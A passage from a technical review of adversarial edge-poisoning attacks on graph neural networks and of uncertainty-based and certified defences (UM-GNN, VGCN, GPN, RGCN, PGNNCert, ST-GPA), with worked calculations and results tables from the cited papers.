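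The FGA results fit this explanation well. Each attack changes only a few edges around one paper, so the teacher's predictions for nearly all the other papers should stay about as good as on the clean graph. An equal-weight student on a clean graph misclassifies 19.5% of Cora's test papers and 28.2% of Citeseer's. UM-GNN misclassifies similar shares of the attacked papers, 21% and 23%, although these may have been easier to classify because a GCN had classified all of them correctly before the attack.

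The student also trains on the teacher's prediction for the target, which is the one the attack corrupts. That prediction has a tiny fraction of the total weight, and the uncertainty formula can change its weight by a factor of 3 at most. One could also leave it out. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues hid some Cora papers from both the teacher and the student during training, the student still classified 73.8% of them correctly, below the teacher's 81.3% but far above the 22% of targets that the GCN classifies correctly after FGA. A student therefore seems able to resist most targeted attacks even with no information from the teacher about the target.

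Features-only prediction probably can't explain the whole result on Cora. If a features-only network trained without a teacher classifies 59.2% of all papers correctly and a GNN about 80.5%, the features-only network can be right about at most 74% of the papers that the GNN classifies correctly. It would then misclassify at least 26% of targets chosen at random from those papers, and probably more, because some of its correct answers will be for papers the GNN gets wrong. The same calculation for Citeseer gives a minimum of only 15%, which is too low to settle the question there.

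### The missing ablation

Four versions of the student, trained on the same poisoned graphs, would separate these effects:

- a student that learns from the true labels alone, without a teacher
- a student that matches the teacher with equal weights
- a student with the printed weights, $1+U$
- a student with the described weights, $1/(1+U)$

Comparing the labels-only student with the equal-weight student would show how much distillation contributes, and comparing the equal-weight student with the one weighted by $1/(1+U)$ would show how much the uncertainty contributes. Including the version with the printed weights would show whether the sign matters. Neither Shanthamallu and colleagues nor the dissertation reports these comparisons, and no later work seems to have run them under attack.

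The closest experiment is by Wu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Knowledge in GNNs for Reliable Distillation into MLPs*. Their student learns from the teacher's prediction for a paper and also from its predictions for some of the paper's neighbours. They compared several ways of choosing these neighbours on clean graphs:

| Which neighbours the student also learns from | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
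|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83.3% | 73.6% | 80.7% |
| A random half | 82.4% | 73.1% | 81.1% |
| Chosen by entropy | 83.6% | 73.7% | 81.3% |
| Chosen by stability | 84.4% | 74.9% | 82.0% |

Choosing neighbours by entropy gained only 0.2 to 0.6 points over using all of them. The paper's own measure gained 1.2 to 1.3 points. It measures how much the entropy of the teacher's prediction changes when random noise is added to the features, so a prediction with high but stable entropy still counts as reliable.

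Wu and colleagues also found that the papers that a student model misclassifies but its teacher classifies correctly mostly have high entropy under the teacher, which supports the idea behind UM-GNN. But their description of the entropy-based method, taken literally, also has the problem of favouring uncertain nodes, because it rescales each node's entropy to between 0 and 1 and uses the result as the probability of choosing that node.

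The effect could be larger on a poisoned graph, where the teacher makes more mistakes for the weights to filter out, or smaller if the attack makes the teacher confident in those mistakes.

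## Whether the uncertainty estimates point to false edges

UM-GNN works best if a poisoned network is less sure where it is wrong. Other defences need false edges to have low probabilities, or attacked nodes to have high uncertainty. Better accuracy under attack doesn't establish any of this, because a method can gain accuracy by relying less on all edges. Defence papers tend to merge three questions:

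- Are the edge probabilities calibrated? Of the edges to which a model gives a 30% probability, about 30% should be genuine.
- Does the network make more mistakes on the nodes it is unsure about?
- Do the attacked nodes and false edges have higher uncertainty than the others?

Edge probabilities can be well calibrated without helping to identify false edges. If an attacker adds 500 edges to Cora, 91% of the listed edges are genuine. A model that gives every listed edge a probability of 0.91 is then perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish the false edges from the genuine ones.

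### When training recovers the edge probabilities

Manenti, Zambon and Alippi (2025), in *Learning Latent Graph Structures and their Uncertainty*, ask when a model trained for prediction also learns the right distribution over edges. In their setting, a random process draws a new graph $A$ from a distribution $P^*_A$ for every example and computes an output $y = f^*(x, A)$ from an input $x$. The learner fits a function $f_\psi$ and an edge distribution $P^\theta_A$ to many pairs of $x$ and $y$, without access to the graphs. The learned edge distribution is calibrated if it equals $P^*_A$.

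The usual training loss compares $y$ with a single best guess. In a counterexample from Manenti and colleagues, a single edge is present 75% of the time, and the output is 1 with the edge and 0 without it. Under absolute error, the best guess is the median output, which is 1 for any edge probability above one half. A model that puts the probability at 0.51 or 0.99 therefore makes the same guess, and has the same loss, as one with the true value. In an experiment in their 2024 preprint, the true edge probability was 0.75, but the loss was almost the same for all edge probabilities from 0.725 to 1.

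Squared error does better here, because the prediction that minimizes it is the mean output, which equals the edge probability. But with two edges, it too can fail to distinguish between different edge probabilities. If the output is the number of edges present, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same mean as 0.9 and 0.1.

Many structure learning methods compute the loss for each sampled graph and then average the losses. In the one-edge example, with edge probability $\theta$, the expected squared error is $0.75(1-\theta) + 0.25\,\theta = 0.75 - 0.5\,\theta$. This is lowest at $\theta = 1$, so training pushes $\theta$ to 1 even though the edge is missing a quarter of the time.

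The solution of Manenti and colleagues is to compare the whole distribution of outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{dist}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\Delta\big(P^*_{y|x},\, P^{\theta,\psi}_{y|x}\big)\Big].$$

In the two-edge example, the outputs 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% in the first case, and 9%, 82% and 9% in the second, so this loss can distinguish the two cases. For $\Delta$, the paper mainly uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which can be estimated by sampling several graphs. The estimate rewards outputs that are close to the observed one and penalises outputs for being too close to each other, which stops the model from collapsing onto a single graph.

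They prove that if this loss reaches zero, the edge distribution is correct and the point predictions are optimal, under four conditions:

- The model can represent the true edge distribution and the true function.
- The measure $\Delta$ is zero only when the two distributions are identical.
- For some inputs, with positive probability, different graphs always give different outputs.
- The learned function $f_\psi$ equals the true one.

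The two-edge example violates the third condition because an output of 1 doesn't show which edge is present. If one neighbour contributed 1 and the other 2, the output would identify the graph. The fourth condition rules out a network that treats missing edges as present and present edges as missing. Such a network could predict perfectly with every edge probability inverted.

### Tests with known probabilities

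Manenti and colleagues tested this on 35,000 synthetic examples with 12 nodes, where each possible edge had a true probability of either 0 or 0.75. The table gives the average error in the learned edge probabilities and the squared error of the predictions. The lowest achievable squared error is about 0.158.

| Training loss | Error in edge probabilities | Squared error of predictions |
|---|---|---|
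| Squared error, averaged over sampled graphs | 0.087 | 0.161 |
| ELBO, adapted from VGCN | 0.082 | 0.191 |
| Squared error of the average prediction | 0.025 | 0.161 |
| Distribution loss | 0.009 | 0.159 |

The predictions in the first row are nearly optimal, yet the edge probabilities are almost ten times as far from the truth as those learned with the distribution loss. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the right edge probabilities.

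The distribution loss also tolerated some violations of the conditions. When Manenti and colleagues fixed the network's weights at values up to 50% away from the true ones, the average error rose only to 0.028. At up to 80%, it reached 0.047, and the worst single edge was off by 0.28. In another test, they fixed the edge probabilities of two nodes at 0.25 instead of 0.75. The model compensated by raising other probabilities in the same community, including some for edges that don't exist, so a mistake about a few edges can distort the estimates for neighbouring ones.

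The ELBO result is only indirect evidence against VGCN's edge probabilities. The adapted loss learns one distribution for 35,000 examples that each have their own graph, whereas VGCN assumes a single hidden graph behind all the labels. An edge in that hidden graph is either genuine or not, and its probability expresses only the model's uncertainty about which.

The theorem doesn't apply well to Cora either. Cora has one graph, one set of features and few labels, and nearly half of its edges are "starved" with the standard labels. Two graphs that differ only in starved edges give the same predictions for every labelled paper, so the third condition fails. Training on those labels can't recover the probabilities of these edges, whatever loss is used.

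### What a false edge should do to a node's uncertainty

For nodes, Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Posterior Network*, start from how uncertainty ought to behave in a graph with homophily. They propose three axioms:

- A node without neighbours should get a prediction based on its own features alone, with more uncertainty if those features are unlike the training data.
- If a node becomes more epistemically certain on the basis of its own features, its neighbours should become more epistemically certain too.
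- A node should have higher aleatoric uncertainty if its neighbours are individually ambiguous, or if their predictions conflict.

Their model, the Graph Posterior Network (GPN), satisfies all three by counting evidence. A features-only network first gives each node $u$ a pseudo-count $\beta_c(u)$ for each class $c$, as if it had observed the node's label that many times. The count is high if the features resemble those of training nodes in that class. GPN then averages the counts over the graph and adds 1 for each class as a prior:

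$$\alpha_c(v) = 1 + \sum_u \Pi_{vu}\,\beta_c(u).$$

The weights $\Pi_{vu}$ sum to 1 and come from personalised PageRank, a random walk that keeps returning to node $v$. The predicted class probabilities are proportional to the $\alpha_c$. The entropy of these probabilities measures aleatoric uncertainty, and a low total count means high epistemic uncertainty.

Now suppose an attacker links a paper to confident papers of another class. There are two classes, and every paper has 20 pseudo-counts for its own class and none for the other. The result depends on how much of the target's PageRank weight falls on papers of the wrong class:

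| Weight on the wrong class | Evidence for the true class | Evidence for the wrong class | Total evidence | Aleatoric uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.27 |
| 20% | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 8 | 12 | 20 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 2 | 18 | 20 | 0.57 |

Aleatoric uncertainty rises and epistemic uncertainty doesn't change. If the falsely linked papers had 40 pseudo-counts each, a 20% weight on them would raise the total from 20 to 24, so the attack would lower the target's epistemic uncertainty. An attacker could do this by choosing papers with very typical vocabulary, and a defence that looks for high epistemic uncertainty would miss the attack. Aleatoric uncertainty is a better signal, but it falls again once the wrong class dominates the neighbourhood.

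This uncertainty counts as aleatoric in GPN because the graph is taken as given, even though finding out which edges are false would remove the uncertainty. In a model with a distribution over graphs, like VGCN, part of it would count as epistemic.

GPN also allows a check that compares its prediction for a node before and after averaging. The first prediction uses only the node's features, not the edges, so a difference between the two could reveal tampering. However, the two would often differ on clean graphs. In an ablation on Cora-ML, a features-only version reached 52.2% accuracy and GPN reached 81.6%, so their predictions must differ on at least 29% of the papers before any attack.

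### Results on perturbed graphs

When Stadler and colleagues changed a fraction of the edges at random, average aleatoric uncertainty rose for every model they tested, and GPN's average epistemic uncertainty stayed constant. This matches the calculation above. But the changes weren't adversarial, and an average over the graph can't show whether uncertainty rose at the nodes with altered edges or elsewhere.

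GPN is much better at detecting altered features. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered node gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so 50% is no better than guessing. When Stadler and colleagues replaced the features of Cora-ML papers with Gaussian noise, GPN's features-only epistemic score had an AUROC of 100%. With random word lists, which look more like real data, the AUROC was 89%. After averaging over neighbours, these figures fell to 57% and 55%. The averaging lets GPN classify an altered paper correctly, but it also makes the alteration harder to detect.

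Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Stochastic Diffusion for Estimating Uncertainty in Node Classification*, tested a deliberate change to the edges. Their network, GNSD, treats the passing of messages as a diffusion process with random noise. At each step of length $\tau$, it updates the node representations $H_n$ by

$$H_{n+1} = H_n + \tau\big(\tilde A(H_n) - I\big)H_n + g(H_n)\,\Delta W.$$

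The middle term moves each node towards a weighted average of its neighbours, with attention weights $\tilde A$. The last term adds random noise $\Delta W$, scaled by $g$, a learned function of the features and the graph. GNSD runs this process several times, then uses the average entropy of the predictions as aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the final representations as epistemic uncertainty. Lin and colleagues designed $g$ to give connected nodes similar epistemic uncertainty, so a link between two confident nodes is again unlikely to raise it.

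Terminology varies between papers, which makes results hard to compare. *Uncertainty Estimation on Graphs with Structure Informed Stochastic Partial Differential Equations* (2025) builds on a similar idea but associates the average entropy with epistemic uncertainty instead.

Lin and colleagues used DICE to change 30% of the edges in three citation graphs and measured how much of its average confidence each model kept. They also used AUROC to measure how well aleatoric uncertainty separates wrong predictions from right ones on the clean graphs. The table shows both results as percentages.

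| Model | Confidence kept: Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Error detection: Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.5 | 91.6 | 96.5 | 76.0 | 71.0 | 67.5 |
| Block-model network | 79.0 | 87.3 | 90.5 | 78.1 | 71.6 | 69.1 |
| GPN | 90.3 | 92.3 | 94.5 | 76.1 | 75.7 | 72.0 |
| GNSD | 83.6 | 84.1 | 88.8 | 88.0 | 76.0 | 75.9 |

Lin and colleagues interpret GNSD's drop in confidence as a sign that it can detect the change. Zhang and colleagues' block-model network lost even more confidence on Cora, perhaps because DICE blurs the communities that the network uses to sample its graphs.

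A bigger drop in confidence isn't necessarily better, though. A model should lose about as much confidence as accuracy, and Lin and colleagues don't report accuracy on the altered graphs. A defender also has no clean graph to compare against. A targeted attack would hardly change the average confidence. If 100 of Cora's 2,708 papers fell from 90% confidence to 50%, the average would drop by only 1.5 points.

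### Uncertain nodes and wrong predictions

The best-supported claim is that predictions for uncertain nodes are wrong more often. On clean graphs, even an ordinary GCN gives a wrong prediction higher uncertainty than a right one 67% to 76% of the time, and GNSD reaches 88% on Cora. Stadler and colleagues found that aleatoric uncertainty was mostly better than epistemic uncertainty for finding errors, while epistemic was better for finding nodes from unfamiliar classes. There is less evidence for attacked graphs, but UAG's plot of accuracy against label diversity has a similar pattern on them.

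A model can rank its errors well and still be poorly calibrated. The standard measure of calibration, the expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. In the ablation on Cora-ML, GPN had a calibration error of 12.8%, compared with 8.5% for APPNP, a similar network without the evidence counts, but GPN was better at recognising unfamiliar classes.

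An attacker can also target calibration directly. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, 2026) describes edge changes that greatly increase a GNN's calibration error while preserving its accuracy. The attacker has full knowledge of the model, so this is a worst case. Dang also argues that more accurate models, and models for data with more classes, are more vulnerable.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a network is 80% accurate and 80% confident, and an attacker lowers its confidence without changing any predicted class. With three classes, the top class must have a probability of at least 33%, so the gap between accuracy and confidence can grow to 47 points. With seven classes, the minimum is 14% and the gap can reach 66 points. The largest possible gap also increases with the network's accuracy.

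Such an attack could make an uncertainty-based defence reduce the influence of genuine nodes. In the earlier UnGSL example, an attacker who raised a genuine neighbour's entropy from 0.1 to 1.2 before UnGSL recorded it would cut that neighbour's influence by two thirds, even if its predicted class stayed correct.

### Are the attacked nodes the uncertain ones?

There is much less evidence on this question. Zhu and colleagues plot RGCN's variances only for the attacked nodes, while both Stadler and colleagues and Lin and colleagues report averages over the whole graph.

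A score that finds errors well may still be poor at finding attacks, because most errors have nothing to do with an attacker. Suppose a network misclassifies 400 of 2,000 papers without an attack, and an attack causes 40 more errors. A score that flags 60% of all errors and 15% of correct predictions would flag about 500 papers. If it flags the errors caused by the attack at the same 60% rate, they would make up 24 of the flagged papers, or about 5%.

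About 1,000 genuine citations in Cora join papers of different classes. If an attacker adds 500 cross-class edges, a perfect detector of cross-class edges would flag about 1,500, and only a third would be false. A model like VGCN can likewise benefit from lowering the probability of any edge that misleads the classifier, whether or not an attacker added it.

A direct test would be fairly easy, since experimenters know which edges an attack added. After retraining the model on the poisoned graph, they could compare the uncertainty scores of attacked nodes with those of untouched nodes of the same class and degree, and the scores of false edges with those of genuine cross-class edges. An AUROC near 50% would mean that the scores detect unusual nodes and edges but don't distinguish the ones the attacker changed.

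## Attacks that know the defence, and certified alternatives

Even a score that passed such a test could fail in practice, because the false edges in the test would come from an attack that ignores the score. An attacker who knows the defence can restrict the search to false edges that score well. Mujkanovic and colleagues built such attacks, called adaptive attacks, and found that most of the defences they examined were little or no better than an ordinary GCN.

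### Forty-nine defences, seven of them attacked

They sorted 49 published defences by what each one changes (the graph, the training or the architecture) and chose seven to attack, usually the most cited in its category. They made the choice before running any experiments, so they couldn't have picked the seven for being weak:

- Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features.
- GCN-SVD, from the node-copying experiments, uses a low-rank approximation of the graph.
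- Pro-GNN learns a cleaner graph together with the network.
- GRAND trains on randomly altered features.
- GNNGuard filters edges by similarity in every layer.
- RGCN gives less weight to nodes with high variance.
- Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbours with an approximate median.

Mujkanovic and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the model, its parameters, the data and every part of the defence. They tested poisoning and evasion, both global and targeted, on Cora-ML and Citeseer with five data splits. They usually started from a gradient attack and substituted a smoother component for any part of the defence that blocked or distorted the gradients. They then tested the original defence on the perturbed graph.

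GCN-SVD resists Nettack because its low-rank approximation filters out most of the edges that Nettack picks. The gradients through the approximation are also too unstable to be much use to an attacker. To get around this, Mujkanovic and colleagues kept the approximation of the clean graph fixed and weighted each candidate edge by how much of it would survive the filter. Their poisoning attack reduced accuracy on Cora-ML to 24% by changing about 200 edges, 2.5% of the total. The first working version took three days to develop, and the one for Jaccard-GCN took half an hour. In the node-copying experiments, GCN-SVD had done slightly better than copying against ordinary Nettack, so doing well against Nettack is weak evidence that either defence is robust.

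To compare defences over many budgets, Mujkanovic and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of changed edges. They measure the area between this curve and the constant accuracy of a features-only network. They stop measuring once the features-only network does better, since the defender would then be better off ignoring the graph.

Suppose a features-only network has 72% accuracy, and a defended GNN starts at 84% and declines steadily to 72% when the attacker has changed 12% of the edges. The area between the GNN's accuracy curve and the features-only baseline is a triangle of size ½ × 12 × 12 = 72. If an adaptive attack brings the GNN down to 72% by changing only 6% of the edges, the area is 36. Measured robustness has halved, although accuracy under the two attacks differs by only 6 points at the 6% budget.

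By this measure, robustness fell by 40% on average when adaptive attacks replaced non-adaptive ones, and almost half of the defences did worse than a tuned GCN with no defence. As the example shows, a 40% fall in the measure isn't a loss of 40 points of accuracy. The comparison may understate the problem with earlier papers, because the study's non-adaptive attacks were already stronger than the usual ones.

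### RGCN against an attacker who knows it

RGCN is the only one of the seven defences that relies on uncertainty estimates, and a direct gradient attack was enough against it. RGCN has no hard filter or unstable step, so the gradient passes through its variance-based weights. The attack therefore takes these weights into account and favours adversarial neighbours that combine a misleading message with low variance. Many such neighbours exist, because RGCN's variance does not rise when neighbours disagree.

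The edges that Mujkanovic and colleagues found by attacking RGCN also worked well against other defences. This suggests that these edges exploit a weakness RGCN shares with other GNNs, rather than one specific to its variances.

Mujkanovic and colleagues show RGCN's accuracies only as plots. The later paper *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023), which introduced RUNG, gives them as numbers for adaptive targeted attacks on Cora-ML. The budget is the number of changed edges as a share of the target's degree, and the other figures are percentage accuracy on the targets.

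| Budget | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% | 150% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGCN | 84.6 | 46.0 | 18.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Features-only network | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |

For a paper with five neighbours, a 20% budget is one edge. If we interpolate linearly between the first two figures, RGCN falls below the features-only network at a budget of about 6%. That is less than one edge for any paper with fewer than 16 neighbours, so there are almost no budgets at which an attacker can change an edge and RGCN still outperforms the features-only network.

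These were evasion attacks, which are easier for the attacker because the trained model stays fixed. Poisoning might do somewhat less damage at the same budget. Still, the results differ sharply from those in RGCN's own paper. Zhu and colleagues made only a few changes to well-connected targets, and Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* that high-degree nodes are the hardest to attack. Even without a defence, the benchmark's attacks caused errors on only 5% to 28% of these nodes.

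### Defences that the study did not attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues listed VGCN, UAG, UM-GNN and node copying among the 49 defences but attacked none of them, so their study does not settle how robust these four are. RGCN's failure is only weak evidence about them, because their mechanisms are so different from RGCN's. UM-GNN, for instance, is immune to the evasion attack in the table above.

All seven defences lost a large part of their reported advantage, though, and some of the untested ones probably would too. Some adaptive attacks would not need gradients. Against VGCN, for example, an attacker could add only "starved" edges, which are too far from any label for training to lower their probabilities. Cora has many starved edges with the standard training labels, so an attacker should have plenty of room to add false ones.

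A gradient-based poisoning attack on VGCN would be much harder to build, because it would have to differentiate through VGCN's long training run, which updates millions of edge probabilities. An attacker would probably shorten the training or hold some of the probabilities constant, much as Mujkanovic and colleagues dropped a computationally demanding term from Pro-GNN when they attacked it. If a simplified attack fails, it is hard to know whether the defence is strong or the approximation is poor.

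### Later tests

Mujkanovic and colleagues also released their attacked graphs for testing other defences. *GPromptShield* (2026), which defends a method of adapting pretrained GNNs, uses about 2,700 of them, with up to 15% of the edges changed, and treats them as a minimum standard. Running VGCN or UM-GNN on these graphs would be fairly easy. But for a new defence this is a transfer attack, because the edges were chosen to defeat something else. A poor result would show a weakness, but a defence could do well and still fail against an attack designed for it.

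*RGDM* generates synthetic graph structures and adds them to the training data of an existing defence, SG-GSR. In the paper's adaptive test, Metattack changes 25% of the edges in the augmented graph. RGDM still improved significantly on SG-GSR alone on every dataset, but the paper states that this does not certify it against arbitrary white-box attacks.

The test is also an odd match for poisoning. A real poisoner changes the original graph and has to find edges that survive RGDM's processing, but here the attacker edits the defender's intermediate result directly. This gives the attacker more access than usual, but it doesn't test whether an attacker can exploit the way RGDM generates its graphs.

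Ngo and colleagues ran over 453,000 experiments with seven attacks and eight recent defences. They left out attacks designed around a defence's core mechanism, arguing that neither side usually knows the other's method in practice. GNNGuard did best on graphs with homophily. With one changed edge per target, it misclassified 5.9% of the poisoned targets on average. But GNNGuard is also one of the seven defences that lost much of their reported robustness in the 2022 study, so a high rank in this benchmark doesn't imply resistance to an adaptive attacker.

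They ran PR-BCD, a gradient attack that scales to large graphs, both on a surrogate GCN and directly on the defended models, and the results differed only marginally. This may mean that knowing the defence matters less than the 2022 study suggests, though optimising against a defended model is only a first step in adapting an attack to it. On GCN-SVD, for example, ordinary gradients were of little use until Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the unstable component.

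The benchmark also revealed problems with standard test procedures. The usual mix of high-margin, low-margin and random targets contains few high-degree nodes, which makes attacks look stronger. Tuning the attacked model can also change the results. For one attack on one type of GNN, it shifted the poisoning error rate by 15 points on average. In 18 of 45 poisoning comparisons with defended models, the most effective attack was a naive one that picks edges using only node degrees and features, so a defence that withstands several sophisticated attacks may still fail against a simple one.

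### Random draws and noisy gradients

Many Bayesian defences, including VGCN, SpaM and those that use Monte Carlo dropout, make random draws for each prediction. This randomness makes it easy to overestimate their robustness, because the gradient from a single draw may point the attacker in the wrong direction.

Suppose an attacker is choosing between two false edges. The first would raise the average loss by 0.10 and the second by 0.08, but an estimate of either increase from a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.2. With one draw for each edge, the attacker picks the better edge only 53% of the time. This rises to 76% with 100 draws each and 92% with 400. An attack that makes hundreds of such choices with one draw per edge will be weak, so the defence will look strong whether or not its predictions are robust.

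Sampling edges makes this worse when false edges have a joint effect. If a model includes each observed edge with probability 0.25, two particular false edges appear together in only 6% of the sampled graphs. An attack that uses one graph per step will rarely measure their joint effect.

The usual remedy is to average over many draws. If $z_k$ is the $k$-th random draw and $p$ is the predicted probability of the true class, the attacker follows the gradient of

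$$-\ln\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(A', z_k)\right).$$

The average belongs inside the logarithm because the defence averages its probabilities before it picks a class. Averaging the losses instead can give the most weight to draws where the attack has already succeeded. If the true class has a probability of 0.9 in one draw and 0.1 in another, the gradient of the average loss gives the second draw nine times the weight of the first. The formula above weights both draws equally.

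Poisoning attacks must also deal with the randomness of training. When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked Pro-GNN, they found changes that worked only if the defender trained with the same random seed as the attacker. Fully averaging over seeds would require retraining the network many times at every step of the attack, so they instead trained several auxiliary models with different seeds on the clean graph and used a randomly chosen one at each step.

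For GRAND, they did the opposite and fixed the seed, because the random changes to the features made the optimisation too noisy. A fixed seed lets the attacker compare candidate edges under the same conditions, which cancels much of the noise. The attack may find edges that work only for that seed, so the final test should use new seeds.

Randomness can also provide real protection, because an attacker who can't predict the draws has to find changes that work on average. An evaluator can tell real protection from noisy gradients by increasing the number of draws until the attack stops improving, but the defence papers covered here don't include this check. Mistaking noisy gradients for protection is a known problem in image classification, where an earlier study cited by Mujkanovic and colleagues broke seven of nine defences that relied on obscuring their gradients.

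Attackers have also used Bayesian ensembles as surrogates, so that their changes to the graph work against many plausible versions of the target model. Others have used uncertainty estimates to decide which changes to try.

### A guarantee from a majority vote

However many attacks fail, someone may still find one that works. Certified defences aim for a proof that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction. One of them is PGNNCert, by Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*. In its simpler, edge-based version it works as follows:

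1. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns the names of an edge's two nodes into a number, assigns every edge to one of $S$ parts. Each part keeps all the nodes, features and training labels but only its own edges.
2. The defender trains a separate GNN on each part.
3. Each GNN classifies the node using only the edges in its part, and the class with the most votes wins.

Adding or deleting an edge changes only one part, so it can affect only one of the $S$ votes. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. If the winner has $n_a$ votes and the runner-up $n_b$, the prediction is safe against any

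$$P = \left\lfloor \frac{n_a - n_b - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

edge changes, where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose there are 15 parts, and a paper gets 10 votes for machine learning, 4 for biology and 1 for physics. After two changes the worst possible count is 8 to 6, and machine learning still wins. A third change could make it 7 to 7. The prediction is certified against three changes if machine learning wins ties, and against two if biology does. This guarantee holds however the attacker chooses the edges and however much the attacker knows about the defence.

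The second, node-based version of PGNNCert splits each edge into two directed edges and puts all of a node's outgoing edges in the same part. An attacker who adds a new node with a thousand edges therefore changes only one vote, but a false edge between two existing nodes can change two.

### How much the certificate is worth

Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes that the vote classifies correctly and that are safe at a given perturbation size. On Cora-ML with 60 parts, the node-based version had a certified accuracy of 58.8% at a perturbation size of 25. Li and colleagues describe this as 25 arbitrary edges and nodes, but their theorem for node classification counts each changed edge twice. By that count, the guarantee covers 25 added nodes but only 12 changed edges.

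Twelve edges are about 0.14% of the graph, far below the 5% common in global attacks. They are more meaningful in a targeted attack, where the usual budget is the target's degree plus two. That would be about eight changes for the average paper in this version of Cora-ML, which has between five and six neighbours.

Li and colleagues also ran Metattack with 40 changes, more than the certificate covers, and accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 66.1%. The defence seems more robust than its guarantee, possibly because it hardly uses the edges. The 8,416 edges are split into 60 parts, so each part has about 140 edges for almost 3,000 papers, and at least 90% of the papers have no neighbours in it. The GNN can classify those papers only by their features.

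Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, compared PGNNCert with a network that uses only features. On the same data splits, the features-only network's accuracy was higher than PGNNCert's certified accuracy with 60 parts on every dataset. Since edge changes cannot affect the features-only network, they call PGNNCert's guarantee against such changes "vacuous". They also argue that PGNNCert's guarantee against altered features fails for node classification, because every part contains every node and its features.

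More parts allow a larger certificate, because the number of certified changes can't exceed half the number of parts, but they also leave each GNN with fewer edges. Gosch and colleagues found that on Cora-ML, simple division into more than about 30 parts did worse than the features-only network.

ST-GPA fills the gaps in each part with synthetic edges. It trains a first GNN on the part, adds edges between pairs of nodes that this GNN confidently places in the same class, and trains a second GNN on the expanded part. The synthetic edges depend only on the data in that part, so a false edge can still affect only one vote. With 800 parts, ST-GPA could in principle certify a prediction against 400 changes.

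On Cora-ML, this raised the vote's accuracy on the clean graph to about 76%, compared with 74% for the features-only network. The certificate is therefore no longer trivial, but the margin is small. With 800 parts, each GNN gets about ten of the 7,981 real edges, an even smaller share than survives in a sample from the block model. APPNP, the best of the ordinary GNNs that Gosch and colleagues trained on the whole graph, reached 85.1%, so the certified vote is about nine points less accurate on the clean graph. The method also depends on homophily. In tests on synthetic graphs, it began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class.

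ST-GPA could be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. Gosch and colleagues took edges from a strong poisoning attack on a GCN and found that these edges had little effect on the vote. But this was a transfer attack. An adaptive attack would have to account for the division into parts and the training of hundreds of GNNs, and they leave its design as an open problem.

### Why a posterior gives no such guarantee

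A Bayesian defence that averages over sampled graphs can also look like a vote. Suppose VGCN draws 16 graphs, and 14 lead to the right class and 2 to the same wrong class. The right class leads by 12, so PGNNCert's formula would seem to certify the prediction against about six changes.

VGCN's 16 votes certify nothing, because they aren't separate. VGCN samples all its graphs from one posterior and uses the same GCN weights for each, and both the posterior and the weights come from the same poisoned graph. A single false edge can therefore shift all 16 votes. PGNNCert prevents this with a hash function. Its guarantee comes from keeping the parts separate during training, so drawing 1,000 graphs from VGCN's posterior instead of 16 would not provide one.

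If a model gives an edge a 1% posterior probability of being genuine, that figure is valid on the assumption that the model describes how the edges arose. A poisoner can study the model and choose the edges for which its probabilities are most wrong, rather than drawing edges from its prior. Even perfect calibration on ordinary graphs therefore does not limit the damage from the worst graph an attacker can produce within budget.

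The two approaches can work together, since any kind of network can produce the votes. A defender could train VGCN or UM-GNN on every part, using fixed random seeds because the proof requires the same part always to produce the same network. ST-GPA already uses confidence to choose its synthetic edges. If that confidence is misplaced, the vote may become less accurate and certify fewer nodes, but any guarantees it gives remain valid.
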